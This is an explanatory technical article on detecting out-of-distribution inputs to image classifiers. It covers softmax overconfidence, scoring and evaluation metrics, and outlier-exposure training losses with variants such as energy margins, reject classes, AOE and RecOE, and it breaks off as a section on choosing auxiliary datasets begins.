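# Training classifiers on borrowed and generated outliers to detect unfamiliar inputs

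## Why a classifier is confident about things it has never seen

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Its designers usually assume that every picture it later receives will come from the same source as those examples. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption and notes that, in practice, classifiers also receive many other kinds of input. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising these other inputs. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition are neighbouring fields that developed separately around much the same problem.

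A classifier given an unfamiliar input still returns one of its usual answers, often with a high probability, and raises no error. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the example of a medical diagnosis model that classifies difficult cases with high confidence when it should flag them for a doctor.

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the distribution the classifier was trained on and belong to one of its classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from elsewhere and, unless noted otherwise, belong to none of its classes. The running example is a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, bird, dog, ship and truck. The classifier receives a picture of a house number from SVHN, a collection of digits photographed on buildings,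 so none of its ten possible answers is right.

### Logits and softmax

The last layer of the network outputs one real number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows. None of the probability can go to "none of these", so the closest the classifier can come to abstaining is to give each of the ten classes 10%, which requires ten equal logits. Ordinary training does nothing to make the logits equal for a picture of a house number. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged over the training examples, and it has no term for pictures outside the ten classes.

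The exponential adds to the difficulty by turning small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. If nine logits are 0 and the tenth is 3, the top class gets a probability of 69%. Raising the tenth logit to 5 gives 94%, and raising it to 7 gives 99%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%.

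CIFAR-10 classifiers are also confident about images of house numbers. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports that one such classifier's top probability averaged 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80.0% on house numbers. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.98% and 84.22%. The second classifier was also more accurate (5.79% test error against 8.87%), so the two results do not establish a trend, but better training has clearly not eliminated the problem. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from being copied, reports a median top probability above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10 and attributes such overconfidence to the quality of the model, not to the number of classes.

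Part of the explanation is geometric. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein and colleagues proved that when an input is multiplied by an ever larger number, it eventually stays in a single region. The logits there grow at different rates, so the largest one's lead increases without limit and its probability tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, under a very weak condition on the weights. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by a constant, does not prevent it.

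The theorem does not apply directly to images, however, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until their CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of only 8.1, and then forced the result back into the valid pixel range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images.

A house number is an ordinary photograph that doesn't need to be scaled up to get a confident prediction, so a different explanation probably matters more here. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) summarises 2021 work by Pearce and colleagues, who found that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can produce similar activations in the final layer, and that this overlap does more damage than extrapolation. This could happen because a classifier needs only the features that tell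 its ten classes apart, and a feature that separates trucks from frogs may not separate trucks from the digit 7.

Low confidence doesn't always mean that an input is unfamiliar, either. A classifier may give cat and dog 50% each for a blurred image of an animal that could be either one, although both classes are familiar. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites papers since 2016 stating that softmax output can reflect this kind of ambiguity between known classes but not the model's lack of knowledge.

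### Kinds of unfamiliar input

A semantic shift is a change of class, where the picture shows something the classifier has no label for. A covariate shift changes the appearance but not the class, as with blur or a new camera. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry dog as in-distribution because a classifier should still recognise it as a dog, so a detector that rejects it has made a mistake.

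Benchmarks also group OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the ID data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues classify CIFAR-100 as near-OOD because it is a sister dataset of similar photographs in a hundred other classes, such as apples and bottles. They classify house numbers, handwritten digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD data as differing from the ID data only in class, and far-OOD data as also looking obviously different. That rule is hard to apply when the classifier has a thousand classes, and for ImageNet Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them.

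Near-OOD classes can be very similar to the known ones. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) notes that CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 has classes for automobiles and trucks. Classifiers are also not always less confident on far-OOD inputs. The network of Hein and colleagues was more confident on house numbers (80.0%) than on CIFAR-100 (76.4%), and in the 2026 measurement confidence on the two was nearly equal, at 84.22% and 85.98% respectively.

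### Two scores

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class. A low MSP suggests an unfamiliar input.

The energy score uses the logits before softmax has normalised them:

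$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Lower energy means more familiar. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argued for it on the ground that ordinary training pushes the energy of the training data down. They also showed how the two scores are related:

$$\log \mathrm{MSP}(x) = E(x) + \max_k z_k$$

The MSP therefore depends only on how far the top logit leads the others, while the energy also depends on that logit's own value. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had nearly the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. By the formula above, the top logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1, a gap that softmax removed.

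### Measuring detection

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a score over all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen house number as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photograph. A score no better than chance gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, describes a single strict threshold, and it comes in two versions. Suppose a detector has scored twenty CIFAR-10 photographs and twenty house numbers by MSP, with these (invented) results:

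| MSP | CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 14 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 18 | 0 |

One version of FPR95 treats OOD inputs as the positive class. To catch 95% of the house numbers, or nineteen of the twenty, the detector has to flag every input scoring up to 0.90. That also flags two of the twenty photographs, so the FPR95 is 10%. The other version treats ID inputs as positive, so the detector must accept nineteen of the twenty photographs, which means accepting every input scoring 0.85 or higher. It then also accepts six of the twenty house numbers, and the FPR95 is 30%. The scores are the same in both versions, and so is the AUROC, at 97%, because swapping the positive class doesn't change it, as Hendrycks and Gimpel showed.

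Hendrycks and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, while Liu and colleagues count ID inputs as positive. This choice can make a large difference in published figures. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on house numbers with the MSP, Hendrycks and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 28.8%, and Liu and colleagues reported 48.49%. Most of the gap probably comes from the convention, because the AUROCs were nearly the same (91.8% and 91.89%) and both classifiers were wide residual networks with a test error of 5.16%. FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers count the same class as positive.

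### Measuring confidence

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: of all the predictions a calibrated classifier makes with 30% confidence, 30% are correct. To measure it, Hendrycks and colleagues sort $n$ predictions by confidence into bins $B_1, \dots, B_b$ and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The root mean square calibration error is

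$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{|B_i|}{n} \big(\mathrm{acc}(B_i) - \mathrm{conf}(B_i)\big)^2}$$

Earlier work had computed such errors only on in-distribution data. Hendrycks and colleagues added out-of-distribution inputs and counted every prediction on them as wrong, because these inputs have no correct label.

The CIFAR-10 classifier in the 2026 measurement is right on 94.2% of its own test images, and its average confidence on them is 98.0%, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. If half of its inputs were house numbers, its average confidence would be 91% and its accuracy 47%, a gap of 44 points.

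A classifier can detect unfamiliar inputs well without being well calibrated, because detection depends only on the order of the scores. The network that averaged 80.0% confidence on house numbers still reached an AUROC of 85.0%, because its confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs was usually higher. That may be enough for a user who only wants to filter inputs, but not for one who uses the probabilities in a later decision.

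### Scoring afterwards or training on stand-ins

The MSP and the energy score are post-hoc detectors, which work on an already trained classifier and need no outliers. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists several others, including the maximum logit, the distance from an input's features to those of its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and ODIN, which applies temperature scaling to the softmax. These methods need little computation and don't change the classifier's accuracy. However, they depend on how well the classifier already separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and Tang and colleagues object that they filter out confident mistakes without making the classifier less likely to make them.

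The alternative is to change the training. Developers can't train the classifier on the exact inputs it will have to reject, because nobody knows in advance what those will be. Instead, they train it to give low-confidence predictions on stand-in data and hope that it will also have low confidence on other unfamiliar inputs. Stand-ins borrowed from another dataset are called auxiliary outliers, and they must stay separate from the OOD examples used for testing. Stand-ins produced by a generative model, or by sampling in the network's feature space, are called synthetic outliers.

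Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added a term to the loss that pulls predictions on outliers towards equal probabilities for all classes. They trained a generative network to produce these outliers as images at the edge of the training data. A toy experiment with points on a plane had suggested that the location of the outliers matters. A hundred outliers scattered over a wide area left the classifier overconfident just outside the data, while a hundred placed closer to the data did not.

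Training a classifier on borrowed outliers may not help it detect other kinds of unfamiliar images. In one test, training a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers raised the share of house numbers it detected from 13.7% to 99.8%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. But the share it detected from Tiny ImageNet, a set of object photographs not used in training, fell from 13.6% to 9.9%. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 images as outliers did detect nearly all the other unfamiliar images as well.

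A year later Hendrycks and colleagues used large collections of real data instead, a method they called outlier exposure (OE). Salehi and colleagues note that neighbouring fields call much the same idea background modelling or semi-supervised anomaly detection. For CIFAR-10 the borrowed data were web photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding those that also appear in CIFAR. After this training the FPR95 on house numbers, with OOD inputs as the positive class, fell from 28.8% to 4.8%. On CIFAR-100 it fell less, from 43.5% to 28.0%.

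Hein and colleagues trained a classifier using random noise as a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs. Its average confidence on house numbers fell from 80.0% to 32.7%, but on CIFAR-100 it hardly changed, going from 76.4% to 76.1%. The 2026 comparison by Tang and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference between the two datasets when training used real outliers. Outlier exposure lowered average confidence from 84.22% to 55.82% on house numbers, but only from 85.98% to 80.94% on CIFAR-100.

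## How outliers enter the training loss

Outlier exposure changes ordinary training in one place, the loss. At each step the training program draws a batch of labelled ID images and a batch of unlabelled auxiliary outliers, passes both through the same network and adds up two losses. Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathrm{ID}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathrm{outliers}}\big[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))\big]$$

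Here $f_k(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $k$, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction:

$$H(\mathcal{U}; f) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log f_k = \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k$$

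This is the ordinary loss with a label that assigns $1/K$ to every class. Lee and colleagues had used the same penalty, up to a constant, on generated images. The right-hand form is safer to program because it never takes the logarithm of a tiny probability.

The outlier term has a minimum of $\ln K$ (2.30 for ten classes), which it reaches only when all the logits are equal. A developer monitoring it during training should compare it with that minimum, not with zero. Some programs instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, which is the same quantity minus $\ln K$. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the class frequencies as the target when some classes are much more common than others, although the uniform target worked well enough on their datasets.

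### The gradient

Differentiating the right-hand form gives a simple result. The first part contributes $f_k$ and the average contributes $1/K$:

$$\frac{\partial H(\mathcal{U}; f)}{\partial z_k} = f_k - \frac{1}{K}$$

Gradient descent therefore lowers the logit of every class with a probability above $1/K$ and raises the others. Take a classifier with three classes that outputs the logits (4, 1, 0) for an outlier:

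| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Contribution to the loss | 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.36 |
| Gradient | 0.60 | −0.29 | −0.32 |

The loss is 2.40, against a minimum of $\ln 3 = 1.10$. A step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, would change them to (3.40, 1.29, 0.32) and cut the top probability from 94% to 86%. In real training the step changes the network's weights, so it also affects other images with similar features. Outlier exposure can therefore work on images that were not among the outliers, but it can also lower confidence on ID images.

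Nearly all of the loss comes from the two improbable classes. The MSP leaves them out because it uses only the top class's probability. Hendrycks and colleagues found that, after outlier exposure, $H(\mathcal{U}; f)$ is a better detection score than the MSP, with low values indicating unfamiliar inputs. Switching to it requires no retraining, and it lowered the FPR95 from 38.5% to 33.3% for a CIFAR-100 classifier and from 14.0% to 7.5% for a Tiny ImageNet classifier with 200 classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has ten classes, the FPR95 fell only from 9.5% to 9.0%.

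The three gradients in the table sum to zero, as they do for any logits, so the outlier term changes the differences between the logits but not their mean. Logits of (0, 0, 0) and (9, 9, 9) give the same loss, although their energies are −1.10 and −10.10. A developer who plans to use the energy score may therefore prefer a loss that acts on the energy directly.

### What a perfectly trained classifier would output

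Suppose the network were flexible enough to output any prediction for any input, and trained until it minimised the loss exactly. Let $p_{in}(x)$ be the density of the ID data at an input $x$, meaning roughly how often such an input occurs there, and $p_{out}(x)$ the density of the auxiliary outliers. The contribution of $x$ to the loss is

$$-\sum_{y=1}^{K} \Big[p_{in}(x)\,p(y|x) + \frac{\lambda\, p_{out}(x)}{K}\Big] \log f_y(x)$$

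where $p(y|x)$ is the true probability of class $y$ for an ID input that looks like $x$. The probabilities $f_y$ must add up to one, and under that constraint a sum of this kind is smallest when each $f_y$ is proportional to its weight in the square brackets. The weights add up to $p_{in}(x) + \lambda p_{out}(x)$, so the optimum is

$$f^*(y|x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)\,p(y|x) + \lambda\, p_{out}(x)/K}{p_{in}(x) + \lambda\, p_{out}(x)}$$

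Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved this result in slightly different notation in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Let $r(x) = p_{in}(x) / (p_{in}(x) + \lambda p_{out}(x))$ be the probability that $x$ is an ID input when ID data and outliers arrive in the ratio 1 to $\lambda$. The optimal prediction is then $r(x)\,p(y|x) + (1 - r(x))/K$, a weighted average of the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution.

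For ten classes, $\lambda = 0.5$ and an image whose class is beyond doubt, the top probability depends on the density ratio as follows:

| $p_{out}/p_{in}$ | $r$ | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Confidence after outlier exposure thus rises with how common an input is among the ID data relative to the outliers. The formula multiplies the weight $\lambda$ by the outlier density and uses neither elsewhere, so doubling $\lambda$ has the same effect as doubling the density of outliers. With $\lambda = 1$, the value in the middle row would be 0.55.

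The formula doesn't cover inputs that occur in neither dataset. For example, if neither the ID data nor the outliers contain house numbers, both densities are zero for them, so the ratio is undefined and the prediction depends on how the network generalises. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to choose outliers that cover the whole input space, at least thinly. They also note that real training may approach the optimum extremely slowly.

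Low confidence can still come from ambiguity between known classes. A photograph that could equally be a cat or a dog gets a top probability of 50% if nothing like it occurs among the outliers, but so does an unambiguous image whose density is 2.5 times as high among the outliers as in the ID data. The problem is worse with two classes, because the optimal prediction for a perfectly ambiguous ID image is 50% for each class, the same as for an input that is certain to be an outlier.

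### The 2018 recipe and its results

Hendrycks and colleagues applied the loss to classifiers that had already finished ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, they trained a wide residual network for 100 epochs (passes through the ID data) and then fine-tuned all its weights for ten more with $\lambda = 0.5$. The learning rate started at 0.1 in the first stage and 0.001 in the second. Each fine-tuning epoch ended when the ID data ran out, so fine-tuning didn't require reading the whole outlier collection.

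They chose $\lambda$ so that classification accuracy hardly changed, and tuned it on validation outliers they made themselves. These included random noise, averages of two ID images, images with inverted colours, and images cut into sixteen patches and shuffled. They did not use the test sets to choose $\lambda$.

The table gives the averages over all test sets, with the MSP as the score and OOD inputs as the positive class:

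| Classifier | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

These averages include some easy cases, since three of the eight test sets for CIFAR-10 consist of noise or computer-drawn blobs. On the five sets of photographs alone, the FPR95 still fell from 40.3% to 14.9%. But the method barely helped when the test images closely resembled the ID data. The AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7% for the CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10 images, and from 61.5% to 63.1% for the scene classifier on 69 new scene categories. The density ratio could explain this, since an image that looks more like the ID data than like the outliers should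 keep its high confidence.

Fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's test error slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training from scratch with outliers gave a lower error (4.26%) and a lower FPR95 (6.15%), but Hendrycks and colleagues used fine-tuning for most experiments because it takes less time and sometimes less memory. Training from scratch is probably worth the extra time for someone with a single small classifier to train.

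A more recent run confirms the improvement on CIFAR-10, but its results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 are less favourable. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a different network, ResNet-18, under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol, with ID inputs as the positive class. For CIFAR-10, outlier exposure cut the FPR95 from 48.2% to 19.8% on near-OOD data and from 31.7% to 13.1% on far-OOD data. For CIFAR-100, the far-OOD FPR95 fell only from 58.7% to 54.8%. For ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes of larger photographs, the far-OOD FPR95 stayed at about 35% and the AUROC dropped from 90.1% to 88.2%.

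For CIFAR-100, the near-OOD FPR95 of 30.7% is the average of 0.2% on Tiny ImageNet and 61.3% on CIFAR-10. The Tiny ImageNet figure is probably so low because the auxiliary outliers came from the same source as the Tiny ImageNet test images, although the classes did not overlap.

### Energy margins, a reject class and a binary head

A uniform target is only one way to use outliers. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the energy instead. They chose two margins, a low one $m_{in}$ for ID inputs and a higher one $m_{out}$ for outliers, and added squared penalties to the usual cross-entropy:

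$$\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{in})^2 \quad \text{for ID inputs}, \qquad \max(0,\, m_{out} - E(x'))^2 \quad \text{for outliers}$$

The loss penalizes an ID input only if its energy is above $m_{in}$, and an outlier only if its energy is below $m_{out}$. If the two penalties have equal weight, the optimal energy is $r(x)\,m_{in} + (1 - r(x))\,m_{out}$. For example, with margins of −20 and −5, an input equally common in both datasets should have an energy of −12.5.

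A second option is to give the classifier an extra output for "none of these", called a reject class or background class, and to label all outliers with that class during training. A third is to leave the classifier's outputs unchanged and add a binary head, a separate output trained to tell ID inputs from outliers.

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out the optimum for each loss and found that the resulting scores all depend on the same $r(x)$. Some of them also include $c(x)$, the probability of the most likely class for an ID input that looks like $x$:

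| Loss | Score | Value at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Binary head | Its output | $r$ |
| Energy margins | Energy | Same ranking as $r$ |
| Reject class | One minus the reject probability | $r$ |
| Reject class | Largest probability of a real class | $r \cdot c$ |
| Outlier exposure | MSP | $r \cdot (c - 1/K) + 1/K$ |

If the OOD inputs encountered in use came from the same distribution as the training outliers, $r$ alone would be the best possible score, and including $c$ would only distort it. For example, an ambiguous animal photograph might have $r = 0.95$ and $c = 0.5$, and a photograph of a pickup truck might have $r = 0.5$ and $c = 1$. The binary head and the energy rank the animal photograph as more familiar, but the MSP of a ten-class classifier trained with outlier exposure ranks the truck higher, at 0.55 versus 0.48.

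In practice, OOD inputs differ from the training outliers, so $c$ can help because it comes from the classification task and doesn't depend on which outliers the developer chose. Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results are consistent with this. A classifier with a reject class reached a mean AUROC of 88.48% when they scored inputs by the reject probability and 90.23% when they used the largest probability of a real class, almost the same as outlier exposure (90.24%). When they trained all the methods the same way, performance was similar overall.

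The choice of score may also explain some of the disagreement about the reject class. Vernekar and colleagues argued for one in 2019, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with a reject option were less competitive, even with outlier exposure, but gave no figures. In the 2026 comparison by Wan and colleagues, neither outlier exposure nor OCL, a method that adds an outlier class, was consistently better. OCL did worse than outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 (a far-OOD FPR95 of 14.4% against 13.1%), better on CIFAR-100 (51.1% against 54.8%) and slightly better on ImageNet-200.

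Training a binary head on outliers can substantially improve a detector that previously used none. Hendrycks and colleagues started from a network with a confidence branch, an additional output that estimates how far to trust the prediction. Training the branch to give low values on outliers reduced its FPR95 from 38.7% to 20.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.9% to 20.1% on Tiny ImageNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a binary head works about as well as outlier exposure if it shares its network with the classifier and the two train together. Methods that did not use class labels did much worse, which suggests that the features learned for classification also matter for detection.

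The same analysis covers detectors that estimate the density of the ID data and flag inputs where it is low. Ranking inputs by their true ID density gives the same order as an ideal binary head trained with uniform noise as the outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues see this equivalence as one reason density estimates perform poorly on images, since training on noise does little to help a detector recognize photographs of other classes.

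Since detection performance is similar, the choice depends mainly on what else the classifier has to do. Outlier exposure suits a system that uses the class probabilities in a later decision, because it is the only one of these losses that directly trains the $K$ class probabilities to be equal on outliers. The optimal energy loss leaves the class probabilities exactly as ordinary training would make them, which is convenient if they are already accurate on ID data. However, the classifier may still give a confident answer for an input with high energy, so the system has to check the energy before using the answer. The energy loss also requires setting two margins. A binary head needs no margins, but the system still has to check the head's output before using the classifier's answer.

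A reject class makes sense when "none of these" is a useful answer. It also avoids the floor of $1/K$ on the top probability, which matters most with few classes. For a two-class classifier, such as one that labels scans healthy or diseased, a reject class or a binary head is probably better, because a low MSP could mean either a borderline patient or an unsuitable image.

The general idea extends to classifiers that can assign several labels to one image. Hendrycks and colleagues trained such a classifier on CIFAR-10 to lower all its output probabilities on outliers, and its mean AUROC rose from 88.8% to 97.1%.

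### Softer targets: AOE

Wan and colleagues object to the uniform target itself. A school bus has more in common with a truck than with a cat, and a target that gives all three classes equal probability discards this information. They call the result over-softening. Their method, AOE (Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure), replaces the uniform target with a flattened version of the classifier's own prediction:

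$$q_T = \mathrm{softmax}(z / T), \qquad T > 1$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much the target is flattened. At $T = 1$ the target equals the prediction, so the classifier learns nothing from it. At very large $T$ the target is nearly uniform, as in outlier exposure. For the logits (4, 1, 0) and $T = 2$, the target is (0.74, 0.16, 0.10). If the target stays fixed during the step, the gradient on the top logit is 0.936 − 0.736 = 0.20, a third of the 0.60 under outlier exposure.

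The training program also learns the temperature $T$, which is kept between 1 and 10. In the joint version, the outlier loss has two parts, one that pulls $q_T$ towards the uniform distribution and one that pulls the prediction towards $q_T$. An alternating version updates $T$ first and then the network. $T$ settled between 1.5 and 2 whatever its starting value, and declined towards the end of training. The developer discards $T$ after training, so AOE adds no computation when the classifier is used.

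To justify the softer target, Wan and colleagues derive an upper bound on the margin, which they define as the average MSP on ID inputs minus the average MSP on outliers. Let $\mu_{in}$ and $\mu_{out}$ be the average lead of the top logit over the second on ID inputs and outliers, and $v^2$ the variance of that lead on outliers. Apart from a remainder, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu_{in}}} - \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-\mu_{out}}} - \frac{(K-1)e^{-\mu_{out}}}{2\big(1 + (K-1)e^{-\mu_{out}}\big)^2}\, v^2$$

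The formula doesn't support their interpretation of it as a trade-off in which shrinking the leads on outliers too far makes the separation worse. The second fraction is smallest when $\mu_{out} = 0$. Leads can't be negative, so if their average is zero, every lead is zero. The variance is then also zero, which removes the last term. For a given $\mu_{in}$, the bound is therefore highest at the uniform predictions that outlier exposure aims for. Even if the bound did favour AOE, a higher upper limit on the margin would not guarantee a larger margin.

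Another theorem shows that a single training step shrinks the lead on an outlier less with a finite temperature than with a uniform target. This is correct, as the example with $T = 2$ illustrates, but a smaller $\lambda$ would also weaken the step, and the ablations vary $\lambda$ only for AOE. The outlier loss in AOE still has its minimum at the uniform distribution, because for any $T$ above 1 the prediction and its flattened version agree only when all the logits are equal.

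A gentler push could help for a reason outside the bound, which treats $\mu_{in}$ as given. The network uses many of the same features for school buses and trucks, and forcing its predictions on buses to be uniform may also reduce its confidence on trucks. This would have to show up in the experiments, where AOE did have a lower average FPR95 than outlier exposure on every benchmark (ID inputs positive):

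| Test data | Outlier exposure | AOE, joint | AOE, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 19.84% | 17.44% | 18.37% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 13.13% | 10.62% | 11.88% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 30.73% | 30.09% | 30.56% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 54.82% | 46.12% | 45.71% |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 52.55% | 50.83% | 50.53% |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 35.18% | 33.08% | 34.61% |

Most of the gains are around two percentage points. The abstract's 9.11-point figure for CIFAR-100 on far-OOD data comes from the alternating version, while its CIFAR-10 figure comes from the joint version. Images of house numbers account for more than three quarters of the joint version's gain on CIFAR-100. The FPR95 on them fell from 51.8% to 24.7%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs, and on the other three far-OOD sets it fell by two to four points. With a wide residual network instead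 of ResNet-18, the average far-OOD gain shrank to 1.3 points.

A control experiment also casts doubt on the explanation. Wan and colleagues replaced the targets with random soft labels, which contain no information about buses and trucks. On CIFAR-100 with far-OOD data, this lowered the FPR95 from 54.8% to 50.2%, about half of the gain from joint AOE. On CIFAR-10, however, random labels did slightly worse than uniform ones. Fixed temperatures of 4.5 and 5.5 matched AOE's average on CIFAR-100, but their results varied far more between runs. AOE takes little extra work to add to outlier exposure, and developers who try it should include random soft labels as a comparison.

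### Separating features: RecOE

All the losses so far act on the network's outputs. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies its loss to the features, the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. Its method, RecOE, learns one subspace of the feature space that captures most of the variation among ID features and another that does the same for outliers.

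The method first scales each feature vector to length 1 and subtracts an average, computed separately for ID data and outliers. It then projects the result $\hat{z}$ onto a subspace and measures how much the projection loses:

$$E_j(x) = \big\| \hat{z}_j - U_j U_j^{\top} \hat{z}_j \big\|^2, \qquad j \in \{in, out\}$$

The columns of $U_j$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. The detection score is $E_{out}(x) - E_{in}(x)$, and a high score means the input is familiar. For example, ignoring the averages, suppose the feature vector is (0.8, 0.6), the ID subspace is the horizontal axis, and the outlier subspace is the vertical axis. Projecting onto the horizontal axis loses the 0.6, so $E_{in} = 0.6^2 = 0.36$. Projecting onto the vertical axis loses the 0.8, so $E_{out} = 0.8^2 = 0.64$. The score is $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$.

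Training minimises the usual cross-entropy on ID data plus a weighted sum of three terms:

- The fitting term adds up $E_{in}$ over ID inputs and $E_{out}$ over outliers, so that each subspace reconstructs its own data well.
- The separation term is $\max(0, m - E_{out})$ for ID inputs and $\max(0, m - E_{in})$ for outliers. It penalises a subspace for reconstructing the other group's data with an error below the margin $m$.
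- The orthogonality term, $\|U_{in}^{\top} U_{out}\|^2$, penalises directions that the two subspaces share.

These terms update the network as well as the subspaces, so the features themselves move apart. For CIFAR-10, each subspace grows in stages from 32 to 64 dimensions.

Shen and colleagues removed one term at a time and tested the CIFAR-10 classifier again (ID inputs positive):

| Loss | FPR95 | AUROC |
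|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 4.36% | 98.68% |
| Without fitting | 14.89% | 95.83% |
| Without separation | 29.19% | 94.57% |
| Without orthogonality | 4.77% | 98.40% |

Separation matters most, and orthogonality hardly matters. The margin $m$ only works as a margin if the reconstruction error can reach it. Vectors of length 1 have an average no longer than 1, so a feature vector minus that average has a length of at most 2, and the reconstruction error can't exceed 4. The errors can reach the CIFAR-10 margin of 0.5, but the ImageNet margin is 5, so the penalty never switches off and training keeps pushing the errors up. This may be harmless, but anyone adapting the method should choose $m$ with the limit of 4 in mind.

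The outlier subspace also contributes less than one would expect from the design. On ImageNet, a version trained and tested with only the ID subspace had an FPR95 of 38.2%, compared with 36.3% for the full method, whose results varied by about two points between runs. The outlier subspace alone did much worse, at 76.6%. Growing the subspaces in stages made a similarly small difference, since the FPR95 without it was 38.5%.

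Shen and colleagues report that RecOE has an average FPR95 of 4.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.8% for standard outlier exposure, though they took the second figure from an earlier paper and did not rerun that baseline. RecOE made each epoch of fine-tuning 18% slower. Its loss has no term for the class probabilities on outliers, so, as with the energy loss, an outlier can receive a low detection score even when the classifier assigns a high probability to one class.

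Developers who can't retrain their classifier can keep the network frozen and learn only the two subspaces. On ImageNet, this took about a tenth of the time per epoch and left the classifier's predictions unchanged, but its FPR95 was 46.8%, ten points worse than the full method's.

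## Choosing the dataset to borrow from

None of these losses uses the outliers' own labels, so a developer can borrow almost any collection of images. But Hendrycks and colleagues found early in their experiments that the choice is important for detecting OOD inputs from sources the classifier hasn't trained on.

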